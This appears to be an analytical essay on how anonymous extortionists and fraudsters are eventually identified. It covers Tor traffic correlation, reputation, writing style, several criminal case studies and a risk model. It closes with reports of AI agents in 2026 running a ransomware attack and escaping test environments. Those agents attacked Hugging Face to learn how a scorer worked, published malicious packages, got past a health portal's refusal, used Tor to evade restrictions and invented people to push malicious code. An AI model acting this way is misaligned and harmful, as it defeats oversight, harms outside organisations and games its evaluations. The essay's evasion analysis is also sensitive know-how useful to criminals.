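A user counted as exposed if the adversary could trace even one of his connections, and most of his others remained hidden. The standard relay adversary typically exposed between 0.25% and 1.5% of connections. That may be enough to identify someone who visits the same incriminating server every day, but an investigator interested in one particular visit would probably miss it.

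Johnson and colleagues also assumed that an adversary who saw both ends of a connection would always match them correctly. Real investigators may have only rough summaries of the traffic, and with thousands of people online at once, they could match the wrong two ends. The study left out hidden services, the kind of Tor site that ransomware gangs use for chats and leaks, so its figures apply more directly to a criminal who uses Tor to reach an ordinary website, such as his hosting company's login page.

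Tor has changed since then as well. In 2013 each user had three guards and replaced each of them after 30 to 60 days. The study found that an adversary had to wait much longer for a user to choose a bad guard than a bad exit, and each new guard gave the adversary another chance. Tor now normally relies on one guard at a time and keeps it for longer. If an adversary runs 5% of guard capacity, for example, a user who picks twelve guards over six months has a 46% chance of getting at least one bad guard, compared with 10% for a user who picks two. The original percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of today's risk.

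Traffic correlation, unlike payment tracing, works only if someone was watching or logging both ends of the connection at the time. If nobody was, there is no record for a court to demand later.

### What the anonymity trilemma proves

One might hope that a better design would make traffic correlation impossible. Das and colleagues proved in 2018 that every such design has a price, a result they called the anonymity trilemma. It says that a communication system can't have all three of the following:

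- **Strong anonymity.** Someone who watches the whole network can do no better than guess which of two users sent a message, apart from a negligible advantage.
- **Low latency.** Messages arrive with little delay.
- **Low bandwidth overhead.** Users send few dummy messages, which carry no information and only disguise the real ones.

Suppose a network delivers every message within five seconds, and a message comes out at noon. The sender must have put it in during the previous five seconds, so if only three users sent anything in that time, the observer has three suspects. To increase the number of possible senders, the network could hold messages for hours or make everyone send dummy messages all the time. The theorem shows that no design can provide strong anonymity without one or the other.

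Tor wasn't designed to offer strong anonymity against someone who sees the whole network. It can't do so because it is fast enough for browsing and adds relatively little dummy traffic.

The theorem supports only the claim that communication with little delay and little dummy traffic always reveals something to a sufficiently powerful observer. It doesn't show that any given Tor user will be found. It assumes an observer who watches all traffic, and most police forces see only a small part of the internet. Even an observer who breaks the guarantee of strong anonymity may learn little of practical use. Narrowing a million possible senders down to ten thousand breaks it, for example, but still doesn't produce a suspect. The theorem also doesn't rule out strong anonymity in systems that accept long delays or a lot of dummy traffic.

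### Messages to victims and partners

An extortionist has to tell the victim what he wants and where to send the money. If he uses a commercial messaging service, the company has some record of the account, but how much varies by company. Signal says it can tell investigators little more than when an account was created and when it last connected. Telegram announced in September 2024 that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who break its rules.

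Most large gangs run their own chat pages instead. They no longer rely on a messaging company, but the conversations are stored on a server that the gang has to rent, and anyone who seizes or hacks the server may be able to read them. LockBit's negotiation chats became public this way.

The victim also has a copy of the gang's messages. Encryption protects messages from interception, but the recipient can still show them to the police, and a company that has just lost its data has good reason to do so. Investigators don't need a court order if the victim volunteers the messages. A gang can't avoid this by choosing another service, because the victim has to be able to read the threat.

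The victim's copy of the messages usually contains a nickname, a payment address, the times of the messages and the wording. Those details can connect one extortion to another, but a legal name has to come from somewhere else. Messages between criminals tend to be more revealing because colleagues discuss wages, holidays and each other. Most of these messages exist because gangs divide their work, and a lone extortionist would have no colleagues to write to.

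### Why criminals keep the same name

Changing names after every job would be an obvious precaution for a criminal, but many don't do it, usually because a known name is worth money. Victims and affiliates can't sue, so a ransomware victim has to believe that paying will get the files back, and an affiliate has to believe that the core group won't keep his share.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a ransomware gang's reputation is worth, but there is good evidence on darknet sellers, who also depend on their reputations. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) studied eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. On seven of them, a seller whose average customer rating was one point higher on a five-point scale had an estimated 33% to 64% lower risk of disappearing from the market. On the eighth, Pandora, the difference was not statistically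 significant.

Sellers who used the same name on another market also lasted longer. On five markets, their risk of disappearing was 32% to 41% lower. This fits the idea that customers follow a name they trust, but doesn't prove it, because competent sellers would probably earn better ratings, work on more markets and stay in business longer even if customers ignored ratings.

A good reputation seems to help sellers stay in business, but it mattered less for getting rich. The sellers who ended up with the most revenue were mainly those who had sold a lot soon after arriving, and ratings were not the best predictor. A newcomer without a reputation can still do very well.

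A name alone is weak proof of identity, because someone else can register it first on a new market. Many sellers therefore also keep the same encryption key, as did most of the Hansa sellers known to work elsewhere. If a seller on a new market can read messages encrypted with the old public key, customers and investigators can be fairly sure he is the same person.

Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin’ Trajectories in dark net market vendor careers*, used these keys to reconstruct sellers' careers. They collected 21,544 different keys from about 90 markets operating between 2011 and 2015, and could match 2,925 of them to customer feedback, which they used to estimate sales. About 80% of these careers lasted four months on average and brought in very little. Another 50 sellers, about 2%, had long careers across several markets and earned at least $50.8 million,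 31% of the revenue in the data.

The most successful sellers were therefore also the easiest to follow from one market to the next. But the method only works on sellers who kept the same key. A seller who made a new key for each market would look like several unrelated beginners with short careers. So some of the apparent failures may have been careful sellers who were doing well, but we can't tell from the study how many.

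Not everyone keeps the same identity. Booij and colleagues cite earlier research on sellers who registered on the Dream Market forum after police closed two large markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, in 2017. About 60% kept their old identity, and two-thirds of those, or about 40% of all the sellers, kept exactly the same name and key. The remaining 60% or so changed at least something, at a time when they had an unusually good reason to worry about the police.

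A lasting name is a trade-off under the removal test. Criminals could use a new name for each extortion, but they might find fewer affiliates and persuade fewer victims to pay. Even without a reputation, a ransomware gang can decrypt a sample file to show that it holds the right key. It can't prove in the same way that it will delete stolen data. A known name may help there, if only because victims and their negotiators can ask what happened in earlier cases. Ransomware groups sometimes abandon their names, as several did after the police operations of 2024, so the value of a name evidently has limits.

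A name or a key connects one pseudonymous record to another, but doesn't identify anyone by itself. The connection can still be very useful, because a criminal who paid carefully in 2026 may have been less careful in 2021, and if he kept the same name throughout, investigators can use it to look for the older payment.

### Can writing style link two accounts?

People rarely notice their own writing habits, such as which common words they prefer, where they put commas and which spelling mistakes they repeat. Analysts can count these features in texts by a known author and in an anonymous text, then calculate how similar the two are. Language models make this less laborious and can also pick out facts that a writer mentions in passing, such as the weather or a local football team. Such evidence could connect two accounts that have different names, keys and internet addresses.

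The main difficulty with identifying someone by writing style is false matches. Suppose an extortionist also has an account on a forum with 50,000 members. A program that compares writing style has a 90% chance of recognising his account and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. It would produce about 50 false matches and at most one correct one. If investigators also knew that he worked in a time zone shared by one member in 20, they could reduce the false matches to two or three. Writing style is therefore most useful when other records have already reduced the number of suspects, and a match that would justify more investigation might be far too weak to convict anyone.

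For the same reason, knowing how often a method picks the right person from a short list isn't enough. A test with ten candidates, one of whom is certain to be the author, is much easier than searching a forum where the author may never have posted.

It is hard to say whether an extortionist who writes in his own style is making a careless mistake. He has to write to the victim, and all writing has some style. He could disguise his, but doing so in every message for weeks takes effort, so not doing it is closer to a trade-off than a slip. Gangs whose negotiators share prepared replies may give away less about any one member. If an AI system wrote the messages, their style might point to a particular model, but it would not reveal who was running it, because many people use the same model.

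### Can an attacker's methods identify him?

Attackers also have working habits, such as the tools they prefer, the hours they keep and how long they wait before opening what they steal. In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) tested whether these habits could link several attacks to the same group.

The idea relies on beacons, hidden trackers that a company plants in decoy documents. When a thief opens one of these documents, the beacon sends back details such as his internet address, time zone, software and whether he used Tor. Weinberg's system turned the data from each attack into a profile of 24 numbers, compared it with profiles from earlier attacks and calculated which known group was most likely responsible. It gave older attacks less weight because groups change their habits.

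No suitable public data existed, so Weinberg simulated eight state-backed groups, each carrying out twelve attacks over 18 months. The groups' habits came from published descriptions of real hackers. The results show only what would happen if real groups behaved like the simulated ones, and none of the simulated groups was a ransomware gang.

The system named the right group 30.7% of the time. Random guessing among eight groups would be right 12.5% of the time, so the profiles contained some information. A simpler method, which compared each new attack with every group's average profile, was right 43.2% of the time, although the difference was not statistically significant. Weinberg doesn't report a separate rate of false matches, but the true culprit was nearly always one of the candidates, so even the simpler method must have named the wrong group more than half the time. In a real investigation,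 the culprit might not be on the list at all, which would make wrong matches more likely.

The groups were too alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, two attacks by the same group had an average similarity of 0.848, compared with 0.802 for two attacks by different groups. More data from earlier attacks didn't reliably help. Accuracy didn't clearly change when the simulated attackers tried harder to hide, staying between 21% and 25%.

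Weinberg concludes that companies can use beacons without worrying that attackers will become more evasive and harder to identify. That seems too optimistic. If a method is inaccurate from the start, evasion can't make it much worse. Real attackers might also respond in ways the simulation didn't include, such as never opening the documents on a connected computer.

If every skilled group uses Tor, changes its tools often and works inside virtual machines, those habits can't distinguish one group from another. A hosting account or ransom address can still be unique to one customer or gang, however ordinary its behaviour is. Weinberg suggests that a group's choice of victims, working hours and reused servers might separate the groups better, but hasn't yet tested this.

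## Would an operator who never slips still be exposed?

No published case seems to show investigators identifying an extortionist who made no mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from a Romanian fraud gang, a man who robbed a drug market, and a married couple who laundered stolen bitcoin. None of them demanded ransoms, but they all had to stay hidden for years while holding or moving criminal money. Investigators eventually caught them all, so their cases can show how precautions fail but not how often.

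### The Bayrob gang

From about 2007, Bogdan Nicolescu, Radu Miclaus and Tiberiu Danet used fake eBay auctions to sell cars that didn't exist. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Nicolescu* (2021), the gang did this more than 1,000 times and took between $3.5 million and $4.5 million. It later stole card details and used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency.

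The investigators described the gang's precautions to the podcast Darknet Diaries. Its members kept separate computers for work, encrypted their e-mails and chats, and never knowingly used their home internet connections for crime. They connected through strangers' Wi-Fi, then through Tor and a chain of infected computers. Romanian police traced one internet address to a schoolteacher.

The gang still had to collect its victims' money, so it recruited money mules in the United States. Stacy Whittaker, the FBI agent who opened the case in 2007, traced payments to several European countries, where people collected them using mostly Romanian identity documents. After five years she had a long list of victims and mules but no names for the leaders.

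Liam O'Murchu, a researcher at the security company Symantec, found a way to watch some of the gang's traffic by deliberately infecting a computer that the gang might use as part of its chain. The chance that the gang would pick his first machine was roughly 1 in 6,000. He learned that the gang preferred fast computers in Romania, so he rented one there and improved the odds to about 1 in 40. Most of the traffic he captured was encrypted, but occasionally someone sent unencrypted attachments, including a spreadsheet that listed each member's share of the profits by nickname.

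The first real name came from AOL, whose free service the gang used as a last relay before reaching ordinary websites. Eoin Miller, of AOL's security team, said that a gang member typed his personal address into the login page of the e-mail provider GMX, then typed one he used for crime within ten seconds. GMX did not encrypt the login form at the time, so AOL could read both addresses. Miller searched Facebook for the personal one and found Miclaus. Security Boulevard (2019), in its account of the trial, says instead that Miclaus accidentally logged in to a personal AOL account in 2013. In both versions, he used a personal account over the connection he kept for crime.

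This was a slip, since no fraud depended on it, and a very rare one. If three people had each logged in, say, twice a day for six years, they would have logged in about 13,000 times. O'Murchu called it "one ten-second period out of three years of monitoring data". But the mistake was probably noticed only because the gang was sending its traffic through a company that was recording it.

The name wasn't enough to charge anyone. Romanian police found that Miclaus was exchanging encrypted messages with two other men, but couldn't read them. In 2015 Danet flew to Miami to visit friends. While customs officers interviewed him, FBI specialists copied his phone, which contained saved chats about the gang's business. The trip was a personal contact, but carrying those chats across the border was an avoidable mistake. Danet stopped saving chats afterwards, although he didn't know the FBI had copied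 them.

Romanian police arrested the three men in 2016, nine years after the frauds began. Danet pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the other two in 2019. By then investigators had also compared Danet's holiday photographs with the login history of an account belonging to "Amightysa". The account had been inactive during about thirty of his holidays. Staying offline on holiday wasn't a mistake, but it still helped prove that the account was his. Investigators could make this comparison only after seizing his computer, so it confirmed his role but didn't lead them to him.

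Bayrob mostly supports the slip explanation. After years of the group's unavoidable contact with victims and mules, the FBI knew only which country the group was in. It was a careless mistake lasting ten seconds that let the FBI identify a person.

### James Zhong's stolen bitcoin

James Zhong's precautions seem to have worked for longer. In September 2012 he took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road, an online drug market, using nine accounts that Forkast's *Seizure, guilty plea in US$3.36 bln stolen Silk Road Bitcoin case* describes as fraudulent. LittleSis' *James Zhong*, an entry in a public database, adds that he used a mixer and an overseas exchange to make the bitcoin harder to trace. According to the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022), agents searched his house in Georgia in November 2021 and seized nearly 50,700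 bitcoin, some of it on a small computer hidden in a popcorn tin. Zhong pleaded guilty a year later.

The Verge's *Bitcoin silk road recovered investigators billions* (2022) reports that the man holding the bitcoin had seemingly tipped off the authorities to it himself a few years earlier. That was a slip if he mentioned it for no good reason, but it looks more like a personal contact if he needed their help with another problem in his life.

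But owning a lot of bitcoin isn't a crime, so a tip about his wealth would have been useless unless investigators could connect the coins to the theft. The blockchain still held the transactions from 2012. When Zhong made them, commercial tracing companies barely existed, and he couldn't have known how well analysts would later group addresses and label exchanges. Fortune (2022) describes the seizure as the end of "a decade of hunting". The evidence is consistent with investigators being able to interpret the old transactions once they had both better methods and a person to compare them with, though it is hard to say how much the methods contributed.

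### The Bitfinex launderers

In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and stole about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million. According to the Justice Department's *2016 Bitfinex Hack*, he then enlisted his wife, Heather Morgan, to help launder the money. Both later pleaded guilty.

*Statement of Facts* (Janczewski, 2022), the affidavit supporting the couple's arrest, describes how federal agents traced the coins. The couple had opened exchange accounts under false names, split the money into thousands of small transactions, passed it through the darknet market AlphaBay and converted some of it into Monero. TRM Labs, a blockchain tracing company, says they grew bolder from 2019 and began moving tens of millions of dollars at a time.

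The false names worked until an exchange checked them. In early 2017 one exchange asked the holders of seven accounts to prove their identities. Nobody did, so it froze the accounts, which held about $186,000. Another exchange later froze an account holding about $155,000 after its owner stopped answering questions.

The accounts the couple held in their own names passed the checks but also connected them to the theft. By February 2017 some of the stolen money had reached an account that Lichtenstein had opened two years earlier with his driving licence and a photograph of himself. He used the account to buy gold and gave his home address for delivery.

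Lichtenstein's use of his own name was a trade-off rather than simply a slip. He wanted to spend the money, and he could have lost all of it by using an account under a false name. He could have paid a middleman or used a more tolerant exchange instead, but he had to deal with some such service to get anything from the theft.

The couple's use of a $500 Walmart gift card looks more careless. They bought it in May 2020 through an internet address that Lichtenstein rented in his own name, paying with coins that agents later traced to their laundering accounts. Someone then used the card to buy things under Morgan's name and had them sent to the couple's home, much as the food in Thalha Jubair's case allegedly went to his apartment complex. Without the gift card, agents would still have had Lichtenstein's verified accounts.

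Agents arrested the couple in February 2022, five and a half years after the theft. But their precautions had already failed by February 2017, when a trail existed from the theft to Lichtenstein's verified account. Investigators hadn't yet pieced it together. AlphaBay was meant to break the trail, since a customer could deposit one set of coins and withdraw another. Police closed the market in July 2017, and its seized records may have let them match deposits to withdrawals, though that is a guess.

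About 79% of the stolen coins had never left the original wallet. In 2021 agents used a search warrant to copy Lichtenstein's cloud storage, and on 31 January 2022 they decrypted a file there that listed the wallet's private keys. They used the keys to seize 94,636 bitcoin, worth about $3.6 billion. DSHR's Blog (2022) notes that the affidavit doesn't explain how they decrypted the file. Leaving those coins alone didn't protect them, because Lichtenstein had spent others from the same theft and kept the keys to everything in one place.

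### Satoshi Nakamoto's untouched coins

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, comes closer to having no contact. Nakamoto published the design in 2008, started the network in January 2009 and stopped writing to other developers in 2011. Researchers estimate from patterns in the earliest blocks that a single miner, probably Nakamoto, earned roughly 1.1 million bitcoin. Apart from a few early transfers, these coins appear never to have moved, and nobody has proved who controls them.

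The contact explanation predicts this. Anyone can see the coins, but their owner has not had to show identity documents to an exchange or take delivery of anything from a shop.

Still, the case is weak evidence. The coins may have stayed unspent because Nakamoto died or lost the keys, rather than out of caution. Inventing Bitcoin wasn't a crime, so investigators with the power to demand records may never have tried hard to identify Nakamoto. An intelligence agency could also know the answer and keep it secret. And Nakamoto did have contact with others, including through many forum posts and e-mails, which people have searched for clues without reaching an answer everyone accepts.

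An extortionist also couldn't copy Nakamoto in full, even by leaving the ransom unspent, because he would still have to contact his victim.

### A model of the risk

The earlier formula treats each dealing with an outsider as a chance of exposure, but it leaves out whether anyone looks at the resulting record, which took years in the Bitfinex case. A more realistic model counts whole operations, each running from the break-in to the payment, and uses three probabilities:

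- *r* is the chance that an operation leaves a record that someone examines.
- *s* is the chance that the operation includes a slip that links the record to the operator.
- *q* is the chance that investigators can link the record to the operator without a slip.

Exposure requires an examined record and either kind of link, so the risk per operation is

*r*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*]

If the operations are independent of each other, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* operations is

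1 − (1 − risk)ⁿ

Suppose *r* is 0.25, *s* is 0.04 and *q* is 0.004. The part in brackets is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.004, or 0.04384, and multiplying that by *r* gives a risk of about 0.011 per operation. Over 100 operations, the operator has a 67% chance of exposure. The table compares this operator with others who never slip, keeping *r* at 0.25. All the values are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

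| Operator | *s* | *q* | Exposed within 100 operations | Exposed within 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes slips | 0.04 | 0.004 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Never slips | 0 | 0.004 | 10% | 63% |
| Never slips, and is harder to link | 0 | 0.0004 | 1% | 10% |
| Never slips, and is impossible to link | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When *s* is zero, the two explanations differ only on the value of *q*. If *q* is also zero, a careful operator can continue indefinitely without being exposed. If *q* is even slightly above zero, he will probably be exposed eventually, but that could take 100 operations or 10,000. People who say that contact always exposes criminals and people who say that careful criminals get away could therefore both be right, if they have different numbers of operations in mind.

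Perfect care makes each operation about eleven times safer in this example, but that advantage disappears if the careful operator carries out eleven times as many operations. After 1,100 operations, he has the same 67% chance of exposure as the careless operator after 100. Being careful therefore helps a great deal if he attacks a handful of companies and retires, but it may not help at all if he uses the added safety to attack thousands.

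### What could *q* be?

The Bayrob case suggests that *q* can be low. The gang committed more than 1,000 frauds, but the FBI didn't learn a leader's name from the gang's dealings with mules before Miclaus slipped. For much of that time, though, only one agent was pursuing the case seriously, so investigators may have left many records unread.

*q* was probably much higher for Lichtenstein, because he cashed out through accounts in his own name and anyone who could follow the coins would find him. That choice counts toward *q* if he made it knowingly and toward *s* if he made it through inattention, so *q* depends partly on how much money and convenience an operator will give up. The anonymity trilemma can't give a value for *q*, because it concerns an observer who watches a whole network.

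Showing that *q* is small would take a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.004, researchers would need about 750 independent, slip-free operations whose records investigators had examined without identifying anyone. No such collection appears to exist, and building one would be hard because if investigators never find the operator, nobody else can be sure that he didn't slip.

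*r* matters as much as *q* because the two are multiplied when *s* is zero. If *r* is 0.05 instead of 0.25, the careful operator's risk over 1,000 operations falls from 63% to 18%. Whittaker said the FBI wouldn't normally open a case over a loss of about $8,600. It opened the Bayrob case because the victim called back a few days later, after working out that her computer was infected. By contrast, Bitfinex offered a reward of up to 5% of any recovered property, potentially more than $400 million, which gave private companies a strong reason to study the coins.

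An operator who attacks more companies has more victims who might call back, so *r* would rise with the number of operations instead of staying at 0.25. Growth would then be more dangerous than the table shows.

### Old records and new methods

An operator can't always calculate his risk when he commits the crime, because *q* may rise later. Suppose he stops after 100 slip-free operations with *q* at 0.004, when his risk is about 10%. If a new tracing method raises *q* to 0.04 a few years later, the risk from those same operations becomes 63%, provided investigators still have the records and re-examine them.

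New information can make old records more useful, just as a new method can. The gaps in Amightysa's logins meant little until the FBI had Danet's photographs, and the Bitcoin transactions from 2012 became more useful once investigators had a reason to look at Zhong.

How much *q* can rise depends on the kind of record. Blockchain payments are the most exposed to methods developed later, because the blockchain is permanent, whereas *q* falls once a hosting company deletes its logs.

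Investigators can't always read the records that survive. They decrypted Lichtenstein's file within about a year of the search, but the FBI still hadn't broken all the encryption on the Bayrob gang's computers when former agents spoke to Darknet Diaries, years after the convictions. It also still couldn't access the cryptocurrency on those machines.

### Are the operations really independent?

The formula treats each operation as independent, but an operator tends to use the same tools and habits every time, so one flaw he hasn't noticed could affect all his work. The Bayrob gang used its chain of infected computers for almost everything, including Google searches, so once Symantec had a machine in the chain, any of the gang's activities might pass through it.

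Suppose there is a 10% chance that an operator's method has a hidden flaw. If it does, *q* is 0.04 in every operation, and if it doesn't, *q* is zero. The average *q* is still 0.004, and *r* is still 0.25. His chance of exposure is now about 6% over 100 operations and 10% over 1,000, compared with 10% and 63% when the operations were independent. It never goes above 10%, because nine operators in ten have no flaw. An operator with the flaw is almost certain to be exposed if he continues for long enough.

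A shared flaw therefore makes running many operations less dangerous on average, but much more dangerous for an operator who has it. Investigators who find the flaw in one operation may be able to use it against all the others, so he could lose years of work at once.

When investigators can combine records, however, adding up the separate risks would underestimate the danger of a long career. No single login gap could have identified Danet. Brian Levine, who prosecuted the Bayrob case, said that five overlaps between the gaps and Danet's holidays would have been curious, while thirty settled the question. If an innocent person had a one-in-two chance of being away during each gap, he would match five gaps one time in 32, but all thirty only about once in a billion. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, since many people take holidays at the same time of year.

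It isn't clear which effect is stronger, and an operator can learn only a little from not having been exposed so far. In the hidden-flaw example, 100 operations without exposure would reduce the chance that he has the flaw from 10% to about 4%. But that reassurance applies only to the methods investigators have used so far.

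## What has exposed AI agents that attacked real systems?

Several AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can work through a long task without a person typing each command. One attack was an extortion. The others were accidents at AI laboratories, whose agents reached outside systems during tests or training. The laboratories' reports give unusually exact dates for when an agent reached an outside system and when somebody noticed.

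### An extortion run by an AI agent

In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026) describes what he believes is the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, which named the unknown operator JADEPUFFER.

The agent got in through an unpatched flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the machine for passwords, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and set the machine to contact an outside server every 30 minutes. It then attacked its real target, a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Afterwards it deleted whole databases.

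Clark's most precise evidence that a machine was in charge is how quickly the agent fixed a failed login. At 19:34:24 UTC the agent created an administrator account for itself, and twelve seconds later its first login failed. The program it had used to scramble the password had probably returned nothing, so the stored password was blank. Within 31 seconds of the failure, the agent sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account, scrambled a new password by another method and recreated the account. The next login worked. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to find the cause and write the fix. That seems right, but a person who only approved each step could have left the same timestamps.

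The agent's commands also contained comments explaining why it was taking each step, including one that introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI means return on investment). People rarely annotate a command they will use once, but language models do it by default.

Clark mentions a "jail" and text "planted" for the agent to read, which suggests the Langflow server was a decoy. Security companies run decoys to watch attackers. If this was one, the agent made no special mistake by entering it, because it looked like any other vulnerable server. Symantec's deliberately infected computer captured the Bayrob gang's traffic in much the same way.

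It is less clear how much a human did. Somebody must have started the agent and given it a purpose, but Clark couldn't see its instructions or configuration. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so a person may have supplied it. A person may also have chosen the victim. Brandefense (2026), a security company's review of the case, points out that everything known about it comes from a single vendor. One of Clark's four lines of evidence for automation is the Bitcoin address, which he says he can't explain.

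### Whose Bitcoin address was it?

The address in the ransom note appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation as an example of one type of address. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Each deposit was moved out immediately, leaving a balance of zero.

Clark offers two explanations. The model may have made up the payment details by repeating an address it had seen many times in its training data, in which case the money would go to a stranger who collects any payments sent there. Or the operator may control the address and have given it to the agent, and the match with the documentation is a coincidence.

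The second reading would require the operator to be the person behind a famous example address, or to have obtained the means to spend from it. Nobody can choose a Bitcoin address, because the software calculates it from secret or random values, and the chance of producing somebody else's by accident is negligible. A third possibility, which Clark doesn't discuss, is that the operator made an ordinary human error by putting the example into the agent's instructions as a placeholder and forgetting to replace it.

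If the payment address belongs to a stranger, tracing a payment would lead investigators to someone who had no part in the crime. The e-mail address may be invented too. Clark found no trace of it in threat databases, victim forums or abuse reports, and he treats it as another detail the model could have generated. If both addresses were wrong, the victim could not have paid or contacted the attacker.

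Paying might not have helped anyway, because the agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could never recover the records, which may be slightly too strong. The agent was evidently reading the output of its commands, so its log could still contain the key, though nothing in the code shows a plan to keep it. *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the same operator later used a second ransomware program, ENCFORGE, in the same environment.

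### Are these slips?

None of these errors led anyone to a person, so they weren't careless mistakes in the sense that matters for identification. The comments come closest, because they were avoidable and the extortion would have worked equally well without them. But Sysdig would still have had the commands and timestamps, and the comments only strengthened its conclusion that the attacker was an AI, without revealing who had started the attack.

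Losing the key hurt the extortion business but not the operator's secrecy. Inventing a payment address would be an even stranger mistake, because extortion can't work without that point of contact. The operator would leave no payment trail, but he would also receive no money.

These errors also have different causes from the human ones. A criminal posts pictures of his cash because he wants people to admire him, and a bored server administrator gets less careful over the months. A language model writes comments or repeats a famous address because its training made that likely, so it may do so in the first minute of its first attack.

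Copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent's mistakes are less independent of each other than those of several affiliates. In the earlier risk model, they would act like the hidden flaw that affects either all of an operator's attacks or none. They could also disappear all at once when the operator switches to a better AI model. Only one case has been documented, so nobody can say how common these mistakes are.

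Speed and volume are less likely to disappear, because they are the reason for using an agent. JADEPUFFER sent more than 600 distinct commands in a short time. At OpenAI, agents overloaded an internal software store on 4 July, and the outage set off an alert. Investigators can infer from such traces that they are probably dealing with a machine, but not who is running it, because many people can run the same one.

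### How Hugging Face's attacker got a name

The laboratory agents reached outside systems through software flaws, misconfigured test environments or internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, quickly discovered the agent that attacked it but didn't know whose it was.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

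Dubach, relaying Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and that it cut them off on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. From these it could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but not which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement.

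OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack while following up a separate alert from 19 July, about an agent's activity on its internal systems. Staff examined an outside storage account where agents had been leaving files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

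The identification therefore depended on combining Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's. Hugging Face had the name of the server in its evidence but had announced four days earlier that it didn't know who was responsible. Perhaps the name didn't obviously belong to OpenAI, or nobody had followed it up yet. OpenAI had the agents and the files but hadn't known they were connected to a crime in the news.

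The agents needed somewhere outside OpenAI to keep stolen credentials and attack files, and the storage account tied them to the attack. That looks more like a necessary contact than a slip like Miclaus's ten-second login. But the match was only possible because OpenAI could search its own systems and chose to make the call, and someone running agents for ransom would do neither.

### Three other discoveries

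Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each model wrote and did. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic informed the organisations it could reach on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

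In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It needed an e-mail address to open an account there, and it tried and failed to get a phone number and the money to pay for one before it found a free e-mail service. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. PyPI's automatic security system then removed it, weeks or months before anyone connected it to Anthropic.

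<br>

The break-in at the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal also came to light through OpenAI. In June, the agent was learning to answer questions about Australian health data when the portal refused it access. It found a way around the refusal and opened files that weren't public, though officials don't believe it saw anyone's medical information. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to the government, OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

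The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its agents through network monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise between seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, and stopped every run within an hour.

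The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Using Tor on a research network was unusual enough to attract attention. AISI could find the source without breaking Tor's anonymity because it owned the machine.

In the most serious run, the agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused it. Someone else who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Both recognised that the code was dangerous by reading it, without seeing AISI's logs. They had no obvious way to learn that it came from a British government test.

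| Target | First access in 2026 | Who noticed | Revealing record | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July | System records, then matching credentials | 2 days for the attack, 9 for its source |
| Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI in August | Internal review | 1 to 3 months |
| Three organisations attacked by Claude | April at the earliest | Anthropic on 24 July | Transcripts of test runs | Up to nearly 4 months |
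| A fourth organisation attacked by Claude | January | Anthropic in August | Transcripts of test runs | 6 to 8 months |
| GitHub users and projects | 25 July | AISI on 28 July | Alert about outgoing traffic | 3 days |

### Records that nobody read

Anthropic had the transcripts of its April incident for roughly three months before anyone looked for it, and then found it in a day. In the earlier risk model, *r* is the chance that someone examines a record. That chance was close to zero until an embarrassing incident at another company raised it.

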